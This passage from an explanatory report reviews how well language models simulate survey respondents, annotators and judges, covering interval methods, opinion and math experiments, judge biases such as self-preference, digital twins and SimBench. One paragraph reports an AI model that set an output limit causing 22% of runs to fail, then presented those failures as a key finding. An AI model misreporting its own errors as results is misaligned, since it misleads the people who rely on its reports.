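The experiments use γ = ½, which makes the last term √(2/*m*). This term allows for the chance that the past questions were unusually easy for the simulator.

| Past questions, *m* | √(2/*m*) | Guaranteed coverage with α = 5% |
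|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points | 75% |
| 200 | 10 points | 85% |
| 800 | 5 points | 90% |
| 20,000 | 1 point | 94% |

Few pollsters have 800 similar past questions, so the formal guarantee will often be well below 95%. Actual coverage can be much better, because the formula has to hold for the worst case. But having fewer than 40 questions also causes a practical problem, because a single miss then exceeds the 2.5% threshold.

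### Why the intervals need widening

With *C* = 1, the method would use standard intervals. These miss about 5% of the time even when the simulator is perfect, so they need to be wider to allow for simulation error.

If every question had the same gap as the running example and we knew all the human rates exactly, then with *C* = 10 the largest *k* that keeps misses at 5% would be about 124, and the interval would be 60% ± 27 points. With *C* = 100, the largest *k* would be about 1,930 and the interval 60% ± 22 points. As *C* grew further, the margin would approach 20 points, the size of the gap, and *k*/*C* would approach 23.

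A large *C* therefore lets the pollster use many simulated answers to remove sampling noise while still allowing for the gap between simulated and human answers. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting intervals are close to the narrowest possible. Any interval that reliably contains the human average has to be about as wide as the typical gap or the uncertainty in the human data, whichever is larger.

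### The hidden pool

We can also interpret the ratio *k*/*C* in terms of people. Suppose the LLM were the call center described earlier, with a hidden pool of κ randomly chosen people.

The expanded paper connects the ratio to the size of this pool through the chi-squared divergence between human and simulated answers. Each question has its own divergence, so we can look at quantiles across questions. For large *C* and known human rates, the paper proves that *k*/*C* lies between

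*z*² / (the 1 − α/2 quantile) and *z*² / (the 1 − 2α quantile).

The chosen number is therefore inversely proportional to a high quantile of the divergence. A simulator that is excellent on most questions but bad on a tenth of them thus gets a low number. When every question has the running example's divergence of 0.167, all the quantiles are equal and *k*/*C* is 3.84/0.167, or 23, as before.

If each of the κ people in a hidden pool always gives the same answer when asked again, the divergence is approximately *Z*²/κ, where *Z* is a standard normal variable. With α = 5%, its 97.5% and 90% quantiles are 5.02/κ and 2.71/κ, so *k*/*C* is between 0.76κ and 1.42κ. For a pool of 20 people, *k*/*C* would be between about 15 and 28, which is reasonably close to the pool's actual size.

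If people's answers vary from one occasion to the next, the method can overestimate the pool. In the extreme case where everyone approves at random with probability 40%, asking one person repeatedly would reveal the population's rate, and *k* would have no limit. It is safer to read *k*/*C* as the number of separate human answers that would give errors of a similar size.

### Different ways to count people

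The number of people also depends on which errors we compare. The error-matched size used earlier for panels of LLM judges compares average squared errors. By that measure, a simulator with the running example's 20-point gap on every question is worth six people, not 23. A sample of 23 people would be off by 20 points or more only about 5% of the time, whereas this simulator is off by 20 points every time. The larger number is suitable for someone who wants a 95% interval, and the smaller one for someone who cares about average accuracy.

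An older measure can give an answer that differs even more. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines a classifier's "rater equivalence" as the size of the smallest panel of human raters that would score at least as well as the classifier. In one example it is 1.96, meaning two raters for 96% of items and one for the rest. If no panel would score as well, it is infinite.

Suppose people split 55-45 on every item, with "approve" more popular on some items and "disapprove" on others, and a simulator always gives the more popular answer. If the score is agreement with another rater, no finite panel that votes by majority can match the simulator, because every such panel sometimes picks the less popular answer. The simulator's rater equivalence is therefore infinite. But its answers to an item are all identical, so the interval in step 2 has zero width and always misses the true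 share, which makes the simulator worth zero people by Huang and colleagues' method. Both results are reasonable, because the simulator predicts individual labels as well as possible but is useless for estimating shares.

These numbers don't imply that a simulator contains realistic people. A real pool of 20 people would contain 20 coherent sets of opinions, but a simulator worth 20 people may not. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compares simulated and real respondents' whole sets of answers to two surveys. No LLM covered the range of real respondents as well as a human sample did. In the main tests, every LLM did worse than a baseline that drew each answer independently of the others.

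### Opinions and math tests

Huang and colleagues tested the general version on two datasets. The first has 385 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with at least 400 answers from American adults. They coded the answers from −1 to 1 and estimated the average. The second has 412 multiple-choice math questions from Eedi, an online education platform, each with at least 100 answers from students aged 11 to 14. For these, they estimated the share of students who answered correctly. The simulators received profiles with 12 attributes for the adults but only three for the students (age, gender and whether they qualified for free school meals).

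Each of 100 trials used a random 60% of the questions to choose *k* and the rest to test the intervals. The table shows the average *k* for a 95% target. "Random guessing" means picking an answer without any information about the question or the people.

| Simulator | Opinion questions | Math questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 10.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 | 5.7 |
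| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 36 | 7.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 27 | 6.3 |
| Random guessing | 17 | 8.0 |

On held-out questions, the estimated miss rate was close to or below the 5% target, at 4.8% to 5.5% for opinions and 3.5% to 5.3% for math. With this many questions, the theory alone guarantees only about 86% coverage, which would allow a miss rate of about 14%.

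The values of *k* are less impressive than they look. Random guessing gets 17 on the opinion questions because its average is near the middle of the scale, and wide intervals around the middle contain most human averages. On the math questions, only DeepSeek-V3 clearly beat random guessing at this target. GPT-4o tied with random guessing here but did somewhat better than it at several less strict targets.

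The widening factor was 2, so we also have to halve *k* to compare it with people. By the same formula without widening, 27 real answers would give an interval as narrow as GPT-4o's 54 simulated ones, and five students would match DeepSeek-V3. Even these figures overstate what the simulators are worth, because the experiments used intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, which are wider than normal intervals and so allow a larger *k*. With a standard normal interval, 14 people or fewer would match GPT-4o.

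The intervals were very wide. GPT-4o's margin on opinions was ±0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1, and even at 80% coverage it was ±0.37. DeepSeek-V3's margin on math was ±60 percentage points. If its simulated students got a question right half the time, the interval would cover everything from 0% to 100%. Asking 30 real students would give a margin of about ±18 points.

These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The expanded paper adds GPT-5 mini and uses intervals that adapt to how much the answers vary. GPT-4o still had the narrowest intervals on opinions, and all the models had wide ones on math. Changing *C* made little difference in these tests. For GPT-5 mini, it changed *k*/*C* by less than 2.

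### Right on average, wrong on some questions

The guarantee applies to the average over questions, which is much weaker than a guarantee for each one. Suppose 5% of questions are about contentious topics, and the interval misses on all of those and none of the others. Coverage is then 95%, which meets the guarantee, but a pollster who asks about a contentious topic gets a wrong interval every time.

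*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) describes LLM predictions as useful for some survey questions and nearly useless for others, in ways that are hard to foresee. In its example, a survey asks whether people would pay $4 more for an oat-milk latte and whether gas stoves should be banned. An LLM may capture how people differ on the latte but give uniform or misleading answers about the stoves. A single *k* for both questions would probably be too small for the first and too large for the second.

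A pollster could choose *k* separately for each topic, but would then have fewer past questions on which to base each choice. With 30 past questions about immigration, the guaranteed coverage for a new immigration question is only 69%.

### When the new question is different

The guarantee also assumes that the new question is drawn at random from the same source as the past ones. If contentious questions rise from 5% of past questions to half of new ones, coverage in the example above falls from 95% to 50%. The cap on the density ratio also limits this loss. If no kind of question is more than *M* times as common among new questions as among past ones, the miss rate grows by at most a factor of *M*.

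The method can fail on a single novel question. Suppose that on every past question 50% of people approved and the simulator gave 60%. With *C* = 10 and known human rates, the largest acceptable *k* is about 500. Then a scandal not reflected in the simulator lowers human approval on a new question to 40%, while the simulator still gives 60%. The interval runs from about 46% to 74% and misses the human rate almost every time. Adding more questions like the past ones would make the guarantee look stronger but wouldn't improve this interval.

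The experiments could not reveal this problem, because random splits make the test questions resemble the past ones. Huang and colleagues also chose opinion questions that were similar to each other. From 1,442 questions, they kept those with five choices that could be ordered, took the 400 whose wording was closest to the average, and removed 15 with faulty choices. This was a sensible way to test the theorem, but researchers often add a question to a real survey because it is unlike the old ones. Training leakage could also make the simulator's gaps smaller on past questions than on new ones.

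Other methods that learn from past questions have the same weakness. Lin and colleagues estimate the whole quantile curve of gaps, and they acknowledge that their guarantees don't cover a shift in the questions either.

A few human answers to the new question can serve as a check and as part of the estimate. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) combines them with simulated answers that each count for a fraction λ of a human one. For each λ, it finds how many simulated answers the interval can include while keeping its coverage. That number multiplied by λ is the "effective synthetic sample size", so 100 simulated answers with a weight of 0.2 count as 20. If the new question is unlike the others, 20 may still be too many, but the error matters less with 200 human answers than with none.

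## Evidence from annotation and from judging AI output

The simulators in the last section did poorly at estimating what a population thinks or knows. Many raters have the narrower job of applying written rules to a text, and recent LLMs agree with people on such tasks about as well as people agree with each other. The models are less reliable when they judge open-ended work, especially their own.

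### Fourteen political science studies

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* takes one yes-or-no concept from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a text discusses taxes or contains negative campaigning. Three PhD students trained in political science independently labeled 100 random texts from each study. Thirteen LLMs labeled the same texts using the same codebook, the definitions and rules that coders follow. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha and omits Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest model.

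| | People with each other | LLMs with people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The students' agreement ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, where they did no better than chance. They had no practice round and didn't discuss difficult cases. This gave them the same information as the models, but a trained team would probably agree more, so the human benchmark is fairly low.

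The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who each labeled 20 texts from one study. Half were the texts on which the LLMs agreed most, and half were those on which they agreed least. The crowd workers agreed with the students less than the LLMs did.

Texts that divided the students also tended to divide the LLMs and the crowd workers. The researchers set aside one student at a time and checked whether the other two agreed. In the studies with higher human agreement, LLMs matched the third student on 89% of texts where the other two agreed and 66% of texts where they disagreed. Two randomly drawn LLM labels differed 7.5% of the time when all three students agreed and 25% of the time when they didn't.

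The 66% figure overstates how well the models do on divisive texts. If two of three people disagree on a yes-or-no label, the third person's label is always the majority label. A model that matches the majority on 66% of split texts matches a randomly chosen student on only 0.66 × 2/3 + 0.34 × 1/3, or about 55%.

### When a different label is not a mistake

When an LLM and a person label a text differently, either may be wrong, or the text and codebook may allow both labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* argues that the last case is common, so researchers shouldn't automatically treat a disagreement with a human label as an LLM error. It finds little reason to prefer careful human coders to recent LLMs on quality alone.

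This is a good argument against treating one person's label as the truth, but it doesn't remove the gap between P and Q, which compares distributions rather than single labels. If an LLM always gives the majority label on texts that split careful coders 55-45, every label is defensible, but the LLM still overstates the majority's share by 45 points. Three coders per text are too few to detect such errors on individual texts. Models and people can also have difficulty with the same texts but tend to choose different labels for them, which would bias any analysis that uses the labels.

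Some disagreement comes from the instructions. Researchers studying whether texts discuss an adversary's domestic politics wrote a new codebook with clearer definitions, explicit inclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent LLMs reached 0.54 to 0.64 agreement with the students. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions. This is only one study, but the improvement is large. Because instructions are part of the context, a better codebook changes P as well as Q and can narrow the gap partly by making people more consistent.

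Some texts will remain ambiguous under any codebook. The paper proposes reporting a range for the final estimate instead of forcing a label on these texts. Suppose 30% of texts are clearly positive, 60% are clearly negative and 10% are ambiguous. The share of positive texts is then between 30% and 40%, depending on how we count the ambiguous ones. To avoid reviewing every text, researchers can use disagreement between LLMs to predict which ones are ambiguous, then correct those predictions with a random sample that people have reviewed. The basic version assumes that all labels on unambiguous texts are right, so the range doesn't allow for mistakes that the LLMs share.

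### The Bridge model

A difference between LLMs and people is easier to call a bias if it follows a pattern. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a statistical model called Bridge to find such patterns. It assumes that each output has a hidden score *Z*_human, which determines how likely people are to give each rating. The judge has its own hidden score,

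*Z*_judge = β *Z*_human + γ₁*X*₁ + γ₂*X*₂ + …,

where the *X*s are measurable features of the output, such as its length. Each γ describes how much a feature raises or lowers the judge's score relative to the human one, and β allows the judge's scores to be more or less extreme.

Nobody can observe the human score directly, but we can calculate the judge's. For a yes-or-no verdict, it is the log odds of the judge's probability *q* of saying yes, log[*q*/(1 − *q*)]. Rearranging the equation gives

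*Z*_human = (*Z*_judge − γ₁*X*₁ − γ₂*X*₂ − …) / β.

The researcher then finds the values of β and the γs that best predict a sample of human ratings. Scales with more than two ratings work the same way, with a cutoff between each rating and the next.

Suppose a judge prefers reply B to reply A with probability 60%, which is a log odds of 0.41, and B has one standard deviation more bold text than A. If β is 1, the cutoff is 0, and γ for bold text is 0.62, as it was for one of the judges tested, the human log odds are 0.41 − 0.62 = −0.21. The predicted probability that a person prefers B is then 45%.

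Maia Polo and colleagues fitted Bridge to six judges, using about 2,800 human ratings from a benchmark called BigGen Bench and 5,000 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Three features had significant effects in the Chatbot Arena data:

| Feature | GPT-4.1 | Range across the six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.54 | −2.05 to −0.54 |
| Creativity and engagement | −0.32 | −1.27 to −0.32 |
| Bold text | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.77 |

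A negative value means that people like the feature more than the judge does. GPT-4.1 had the smallest gap on all three. The gaps were not significant for technical questions alone, but there were fewer of these questions, so gaps were harder to detect.

The result for length is surprising because other research has found that LLM judges favor long replies. Both findings can be true if judges score longer replies higher but people do so even more strongly. In that case, penalizing length to correct the judge's bias would move its scores further from human opinion. Maia Polo and colleagues also point out that the earlier evidence came from comparing average scores for whole AI systems, while theirs comes from comparing individual replies.

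Noise in the judge's scores is another possible explanation. Bridge assumes that the features account for the whole difference between the judge's score and the human one. If people like long replies and the judge is noisy but unbiased, length will help predict human ratings even after accounting for the judge's score, and Bridge will report a negative value for length. This could be why a very small model, GPT-4.1 nano, had the largest values for length and creativity. As the paper notes, Bridge's estimates can mislead when its assumptions are wrong, and they describe associations rather than causes.

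Bridge can also correct a judge using a few human labels. With 20 to 320 labels and no features, it improved the judges' average accuracy, calibration and log-loss (and therefore KL divergence) on both datasets. It did at least as well as ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities, and clearly better on BigGen Bench. Adding features sometimes helped, but most of the improvement came without them.

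Without features, the correction mainly fixes overconfidence. If β is 3, a judge's probability of 95% becomes 73%. But the correction can't change which of two outputs has the higher score, so it can't remove a preference for bold text.

### Grading scales

The range of numbers on a rating scale can affect how closely LLM and human ratings agree. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLMs rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, all of which allowed fractions. They compared each item's average human and LLM scores using a version of the intraclass correlation that, unlike Pearson's correlation, falls when one group's scores are consistently higher.

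Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. With so few items, the difference between 0–5 and 0–100 could easily be due to chance. The best scale also varied by task, with agreement highest on 0–10 for chatbot replies and on 0–100 for sentence similarity.

The choice of judge mattered more. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with people was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral 7B. Changing the temperature of two of the models made little difference.

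LLMs are not fully consistent with themselves across scales either. With all scores converted to a common range, the average LLM's agreement with itself was 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for chatbot replies. A judge's score of 4 out of 5 is therefore not always equivalent to 8 out of 10, and studies that use different scales may not be comparable.

### Judging executive decisions

Professional work is harder to judge because good answers can differ and experts disagree about them. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, asked 47 experts to write 413 problems based on European business cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of what a good answer should include. Two experts then graded each response from six leading models. The graders filled in the checklist, scored the response from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and ranked all the responses. The grading took more than 4,000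 hours.

A response "solved" a problem if it met at least 60% of the checklist and had an average score of at least 3. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, solving 56.9%. On 33 of the problems, answers written by experts solved 92.4% and ranked above every model's answer 74% of the time. The checklist comparison is somewhat unfair, because the experts who wrote these answers had also written the checklists. The experts also made the problems hard for AI by rewriting each one until an LLM met no more than 60% of its checklist. But the rankings came from other experts, who didn't know which answers were human.

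The researchers then had another LLM, DeepSeek V4 Pro, grade the same responses. To measure how similarly two graders ranked the responses, they used Kendall's τ, which is the share of response pairs that both graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For rankings based on the five criteria, τ was 0.48 between the LLM and an individual expert and 0.35 between two experts. Ignoring ties, the LLM and an expert put about 74% of pairs in the same order, compared with about 68% for two experts.

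The LLM also ranked the six models in the same order as the experts, but it exaggerated the differences between them. Its average scores ranged from 2.72 for the worst model to 4.54 for the best, while the experts' ranged from 3.04 to 4.14. On the checklists, its score for Fable 5 was within a point of the experts' (61.0% compared with 61.9%), but its score for Mistral Large was more than 10 points lower than theirs (27.2% compared with 37.8%).

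Arnal and colleagues attribute the high correlation to this exaggeration, but it can't fully explain the result, because τ depends only on the order of the scores, which stretching doesn't change. A more likely reason is that individual experts are noisy. Two experts' scores for the same response have a correlation of only 0.29. A judge with less random error can therefore match an expert better than another expert does, just as a simulator can beat a typical human rater without reaching the noise ceiling.

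### Judges that prefer their own work

EuroExec used a separate model as the judge because LLMs may favor their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested this with 620 medical questions from practicing US physicians. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered every question, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

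self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own model.

Because every judge ranks the same answer, good writing alone does not count as self-preference. All eight models favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions out of eight. The bias persisted when the judges had no grading criteria. Naming the model behind each answer reduced it by about 0.09 positions. The bias was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

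This study had no human raters, so it shows that judges favor their own answers more than other LLMs do, but not whether they favor them more than physicians would. The judges may also favor these answers for qualities they reward in any answer, rather than because the answers are their own. A model that favors cautious answers, for example, will probably write them and also reward them in other models. Either cause would distort comparisons between models in the same way.

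Other studies found a more mixed pattern. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) used a different measure on 20 models and found that eight favored their own output, nine were biased against it, and three were close to neutral. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested that can process images as well as text, and signs that Qwen models also favored each other's output.

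Some apparent self-preference is poor judging. A judge that can't solve a problem may accept its own wrong answer because it can't spot the mistake, and might accept the same mistake from another model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by using similarly capable models as a baseline. On a set of math problems, the adjustment removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference on average, but on the multiple-choice test MMLU, seven of 11 models still significantly favored themselves.

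Models may also judge poorly in professional work, where they can make mistakes without noticing them. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on output length that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Epoch had the models do the work, not grade it, but a judge that doesn't recognize this mistake would have little reason to mark the report down. In an earlier round of the project, models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that involve judgment.

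### Which tasks suit an LLM

How much people agree with each other helps predict whether LLMs will match them. The table sorts the tasks from the grading-scale study by one person's reliability, calculated from the 12-person panel's reliability with the formula used earlier for the noise ceiling. All figures are for the 0–5 scale.

| Task | Reliability of one person | Agreement between LLMs and people | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
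|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of sentences | 0.79 | 0.91 | 10% |
| Toxicity | 0.63 | 0.86 | 13% |
| Moral choices | 0.61 | 0.89 | 10% |
| Summaries | 0.53 | 0.58 | 10% |
| Chatbot replies | 0.43 | 0.52 | 9% |
| Truthfulness | 0.38 | 0.57 | 16% |

LLMs agreed strongly with people on the three tasks where individuals were most reliable. This is partly due to the choice of items, because both kinds of agreement are lower when all the items deserve similar scores. Chatbot replies had the lowest agreement but also the smallest average difference. Even so, by the same formula, a panel of six people would have had a higher reliability than the six LLMs, at about 0.82 versus 0.63 on chatbot replies and 0.87 versus 0.57 on summaries.

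Truthfulness had the largest average difference, probably because the judges often couldn't assess the answers. Li and colleagues note that these answers are hard to score without a reference or more context. The same problem can occur on tasks with known answers. Singh and colleagues trained judges on math solutions, and those judges were less accurate on questions that weren't in their training data. Before relying on a judge, a researcher can have it do the task and ask people to check the results. If it does the task badly, its verdicts need checking too.

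A clear codebook is the condition researchers can control most easily. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends labeling a small random sample by hand, then running several LLMs on more texts and revising the rules wherever the models disagree. Researchers should measure agreement in the sample with a statistic that corrects for chance. In one of the 14 studies, the students gave the same label 90% of the time but had an alpha of only 0.37, because few texts were positive.

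If researchers check only the texts on which the models disagree, they would miss the errors the models share, like those of the nine-judge panel described earlier. They should therefore also have people label a random sample of the texts on which every model agrees.

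## Evidence from surveys, experiments and simulated users

Annotators apply written rules to a text, so an LLM with the same codebook has much of the information it needs. Participants in surveys and experiments say what they think or would do, and no codebook contains those answers. In these studies, LLMs have been best at predicting how a change in wording or circumstances will move the average answer, and worse at reproducing the range of answers and the differences between groups. Many of the best-known figures come from models that are now well out of date, but some of the same failures appear in models from 2026.

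### Seventy American experiments

In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. An effect is the difference in average answers between two conditions, such as reading or not reading a persuasive message. The researchers had GPT-4 (2023) simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond in each condition, then compared the simulated averages across conditions.

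The effects GPT-4 predicted correlated strongly with the actual effects. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper with slightly different data. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. Leakage of study results into the training data can't fully explain the correlation, which stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended.

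Effects can be easier to predict than opinions because errors that are the same in both conditions cancel out. Suppose a message raises approval among people from 40% to 45%, while the simulator gives 60% without the message and 65% with it. The simulator is 20 points too high in both conditions but gets the 5-point effect exactly right. A simulator that gives 40% in both conditions would match people's approval without the message but miss the effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes a similar point in its title.

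GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the size of the effects, which a correlation doesn't show. A researcher who uses a simulation to plan a real experiment could therefore recruit too few people. Suppose the simulation predicts an effect of 10 percentage points and the true effect is 5. When approval is near 50%, about 390 people in each condition give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, but only about a 29% chance of detecting a 5-point effect.

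### Replicated effects and false ones

In the large comparison mentioned earlier, Cui and colleagues (2025) used LLMs to repeat 156 experiments in psychology and management. Hullman and colleagues report that the LLMs reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people.

The share of real effects a simulator replicates means little without its false positive rate. A simulator that always found a significant effect in the expected direction would replicate every real effect, but its results would be uninformative. Suppose a researcher has 100 hypotheses, half of them true. If the simulator gives significant results for 81% of the true hypotheses and 83% of the false ones, then 49% of the hypotheses with significant results are true, compared with 50% of the original set.

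That calculation is probably too pessimistic. Both figures are the highest for any model, and they may come from different models. Some of the original studies may also have missed real effects because they had too few participants. But a replication rate can't measure how serious the problem is, because it leaves out the false positives.

One likely cause of the false positives is that simulated answers vary too little. With *n* participants in each of two conditions, the usual test divides the difference in averages by *s*√(2/*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers. If the difference is 0.1 human standard deviations and each condition has 200 people, the result is 1.0, below the 1.96 needed for significance. If simulated answers have the same two averages but half the spread, the result is 2.0, which is significant. False positives become even more likely if the simulator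 overestimates the effect or if researchers add more simulated participants, which costs almost nothing.

Simulators are also less accurate on interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another, as when a message persuades young people but not old people. *The AI interviewer* describes an earlier version of the study by Cui and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 experiments but only 47% of the interactions. A simulation may therefore give a useful hint about whether a message works on average, but a less reliable one about whom it works on.

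Training models on past experiments can bring their predictions closer to human responses. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues assembled 2.9 million individual responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies entirely new to it, their best fine-tuned model matched the distribution of human responses 36% better. This is a relative gain, so the remaining gap could still be large.

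### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulator of one particular person, built from that person's interviews or past answers. In 2024, Park, Zou and colleagues built twins of about 1,000 people from in-depth interviews and had them answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The twins were 85% as accurate as the people were when they answered the same questions again two weeks later. Toubia and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,058 people, and their twins reached 88% on behavioral economics experiments, also relative to people's own consistency.

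These scores make twins seem closer to the people they copy than they are. In the earlier example, people repeat 80% of their answers, so a score of 85% means the twin gets 68% right. If 60% of people choose the most common answer to each question, a rule that always predicts that answer scores 60/80 = 75% without using any information about the individual. The detailed data about the person then adds only 8 percentage points of accuracy, from 60% to 68%. A normalized score should therefore come with the score of a simple rule like this one.

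Later work has been more critical. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes five systematic distortions, based on preregistered comparisons between twins and people. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a newer study that found twins don't yet replicate the views of the individuals they are modeled on. These findings can be consistent with scores of 85% or 88%, because a twin can get most answers right by giving the answers nearly everyone would give, and still miss how its person differs from others.

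Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, ran four experiments with twins built using methods popular in the survey industry. One system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people wanted in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Newer models and combinations of models didn't help. We would expect this pattern if the models rely mostly on learned results from well-known polls. Twins would then be most accurate on questions where a new poll is least needed.

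### Polls, elections and repeated surveys

Elections are a good test of simulated polls because nobody can train on the result in advance. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated data and same-day polling averages with the results of 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for the simulated data and 6.4 points for the polls. An 8.3-point error in the margin is about 4 points in each party's share. The polls' errors were also large, and with only 14 races, some of the difference could be luck.

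Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a test of whether more information about each respondent would solve the problem. In the study, 996 Americans answered questions about politics and consumer products. The simulators started with no information about each person, then got demographics, and finally got demographics and an interview transcript. The researchers concluded that simulation is suitable for exploring a topic and seeing the rough direction of an answer, but not for measurement.

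Verasight and Prolific earn money from surveys of real people, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Pew, whose synthetic respondents also estimated public opinion poorly, is itself a polling organization. Their results still deserve weight because academic researchers without the same interest have found broadly similar results.

*Consistently Wrong*, a 2026 post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, describes one such study, in which Jahn, Klinke and colleagues ran the same survey about plant-based meat in three successive weeks. They collected three human samples and generated 21 synthetic ones with ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen, for a total of 11,648 observations of 123 variables. The synthetic samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing the human ones. A company that gets the same answer when it repeats a simulated survey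 has therefore learned that the simulator is stable, but the simulator could still be making the same large error each time.

### SimBench

SimBench, the benchmark from Hu and colleagues that scores simulators by total variation distance, covers much more ground than any single survey. It combines 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. They include moral dilemmas, choices between gambles, personality questionnaires, ratings of jokes and factual questions. The score for an item is

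*S* = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)),

where U gives every answer the same probability. A perfect simulator scores 100, and one that is no closer to people than random guessing scores 0. In the running example, TV(P, Q) is 0.20 and TV(P, U) is only 0.10, so the simulator scores −100. Random guessing would have put approval at 50%, which is closer to the human figure of 40% than the simulator's 60% is.

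The denominator is 0 when people are evenly split, so the benchmark instead uses the denominator's average over the whole dataset. If that average is 0.25, the running example scores 20. A positive score on one item therefore doesn't mean the simulator beat random guessing on that item.

Hu and colleagues tested 45 models. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, meaning its error was about 41% lower than that of random guessing. GPT-4.1 scored 34.6, most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0, which is worse than random guessing. Allowing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reason before answering lowered its score to 39.5. Larger models did better within each family, and scores were closely correlated with performance on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning (*r* = 0.94). All these models are now old, and current ones should score higher if those trends have continued.

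Progress may not be smooth. Instruction tuning, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant, improved performance on questions where people mostly agree but reduced it where they are divided. Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. Tuning makes a model better at following the request to simulate a group, but it also concentrates the model's predictions on fewer answers.

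Overstating the majority's share causes little error when most people agree. If people split 90-10 and the simulator predicts 95-5, the distance is 0.05. If people split 55-45 and the simulator predicts 85-15, it is 0.30. Tuning helped larger models more overall. The tuned version of Qwen2.5 72B scored 27.6, and the untuned version scored 13.3. Part of this difference may come from how the predictions were obtained, because the tuned models stated percentages while the researchers read the untuned models' probabilities directly.

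### Too little variety and exaggerated groups

Earlier sections described simulated patients and employees whose answers varied too little. The problem is almost as old as the use of LLMs to simulate people. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and named the problem in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that Pew's synthetic respondents made some answers look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups.

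The two errors go together. If a simulator gives nearly everyone in a group that group's typical answer, people within the group look too similar and the groups look too different. Suppose the population consists of two equal groups:

| | Approval in group A | Approval in group B | Overall approval | Agreement with a random person from the same group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 50% | 52% |
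| Simulator | 90% | 10% | 50% | 58% |

The simulator inflates a 20-point difference between the groups to 80 points. Yet its overall approval rate is exactly right, and it predicts individuals better than another person from their own group would. Someone who checks only the overall rate and individual accuracy would therefore miss the error, and would have to compare the groups to find it.

Simulators are also less accurate for some groups than for others, as Pew found for Republicans and Black adults. In SimBench, Hu and colleagues tested simulators on 6,343 combinations of a question and a group, using questions that groups answered differently. The simulators performed worst on groups defined by religion or ideology. Overall results can hide such failures, because an error of 20 points in a group that makes up a tenth of the population changes the overall result by only 2 points.

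Hullman and colleagues cite proposals to use simulation for small minorities and other groups that are hard to recruit. A simulator's mistakes are hardest to notice for these groups because there are few real answers to compare with, and this weakens one of the main arguments for simulation.

### Simulated customers

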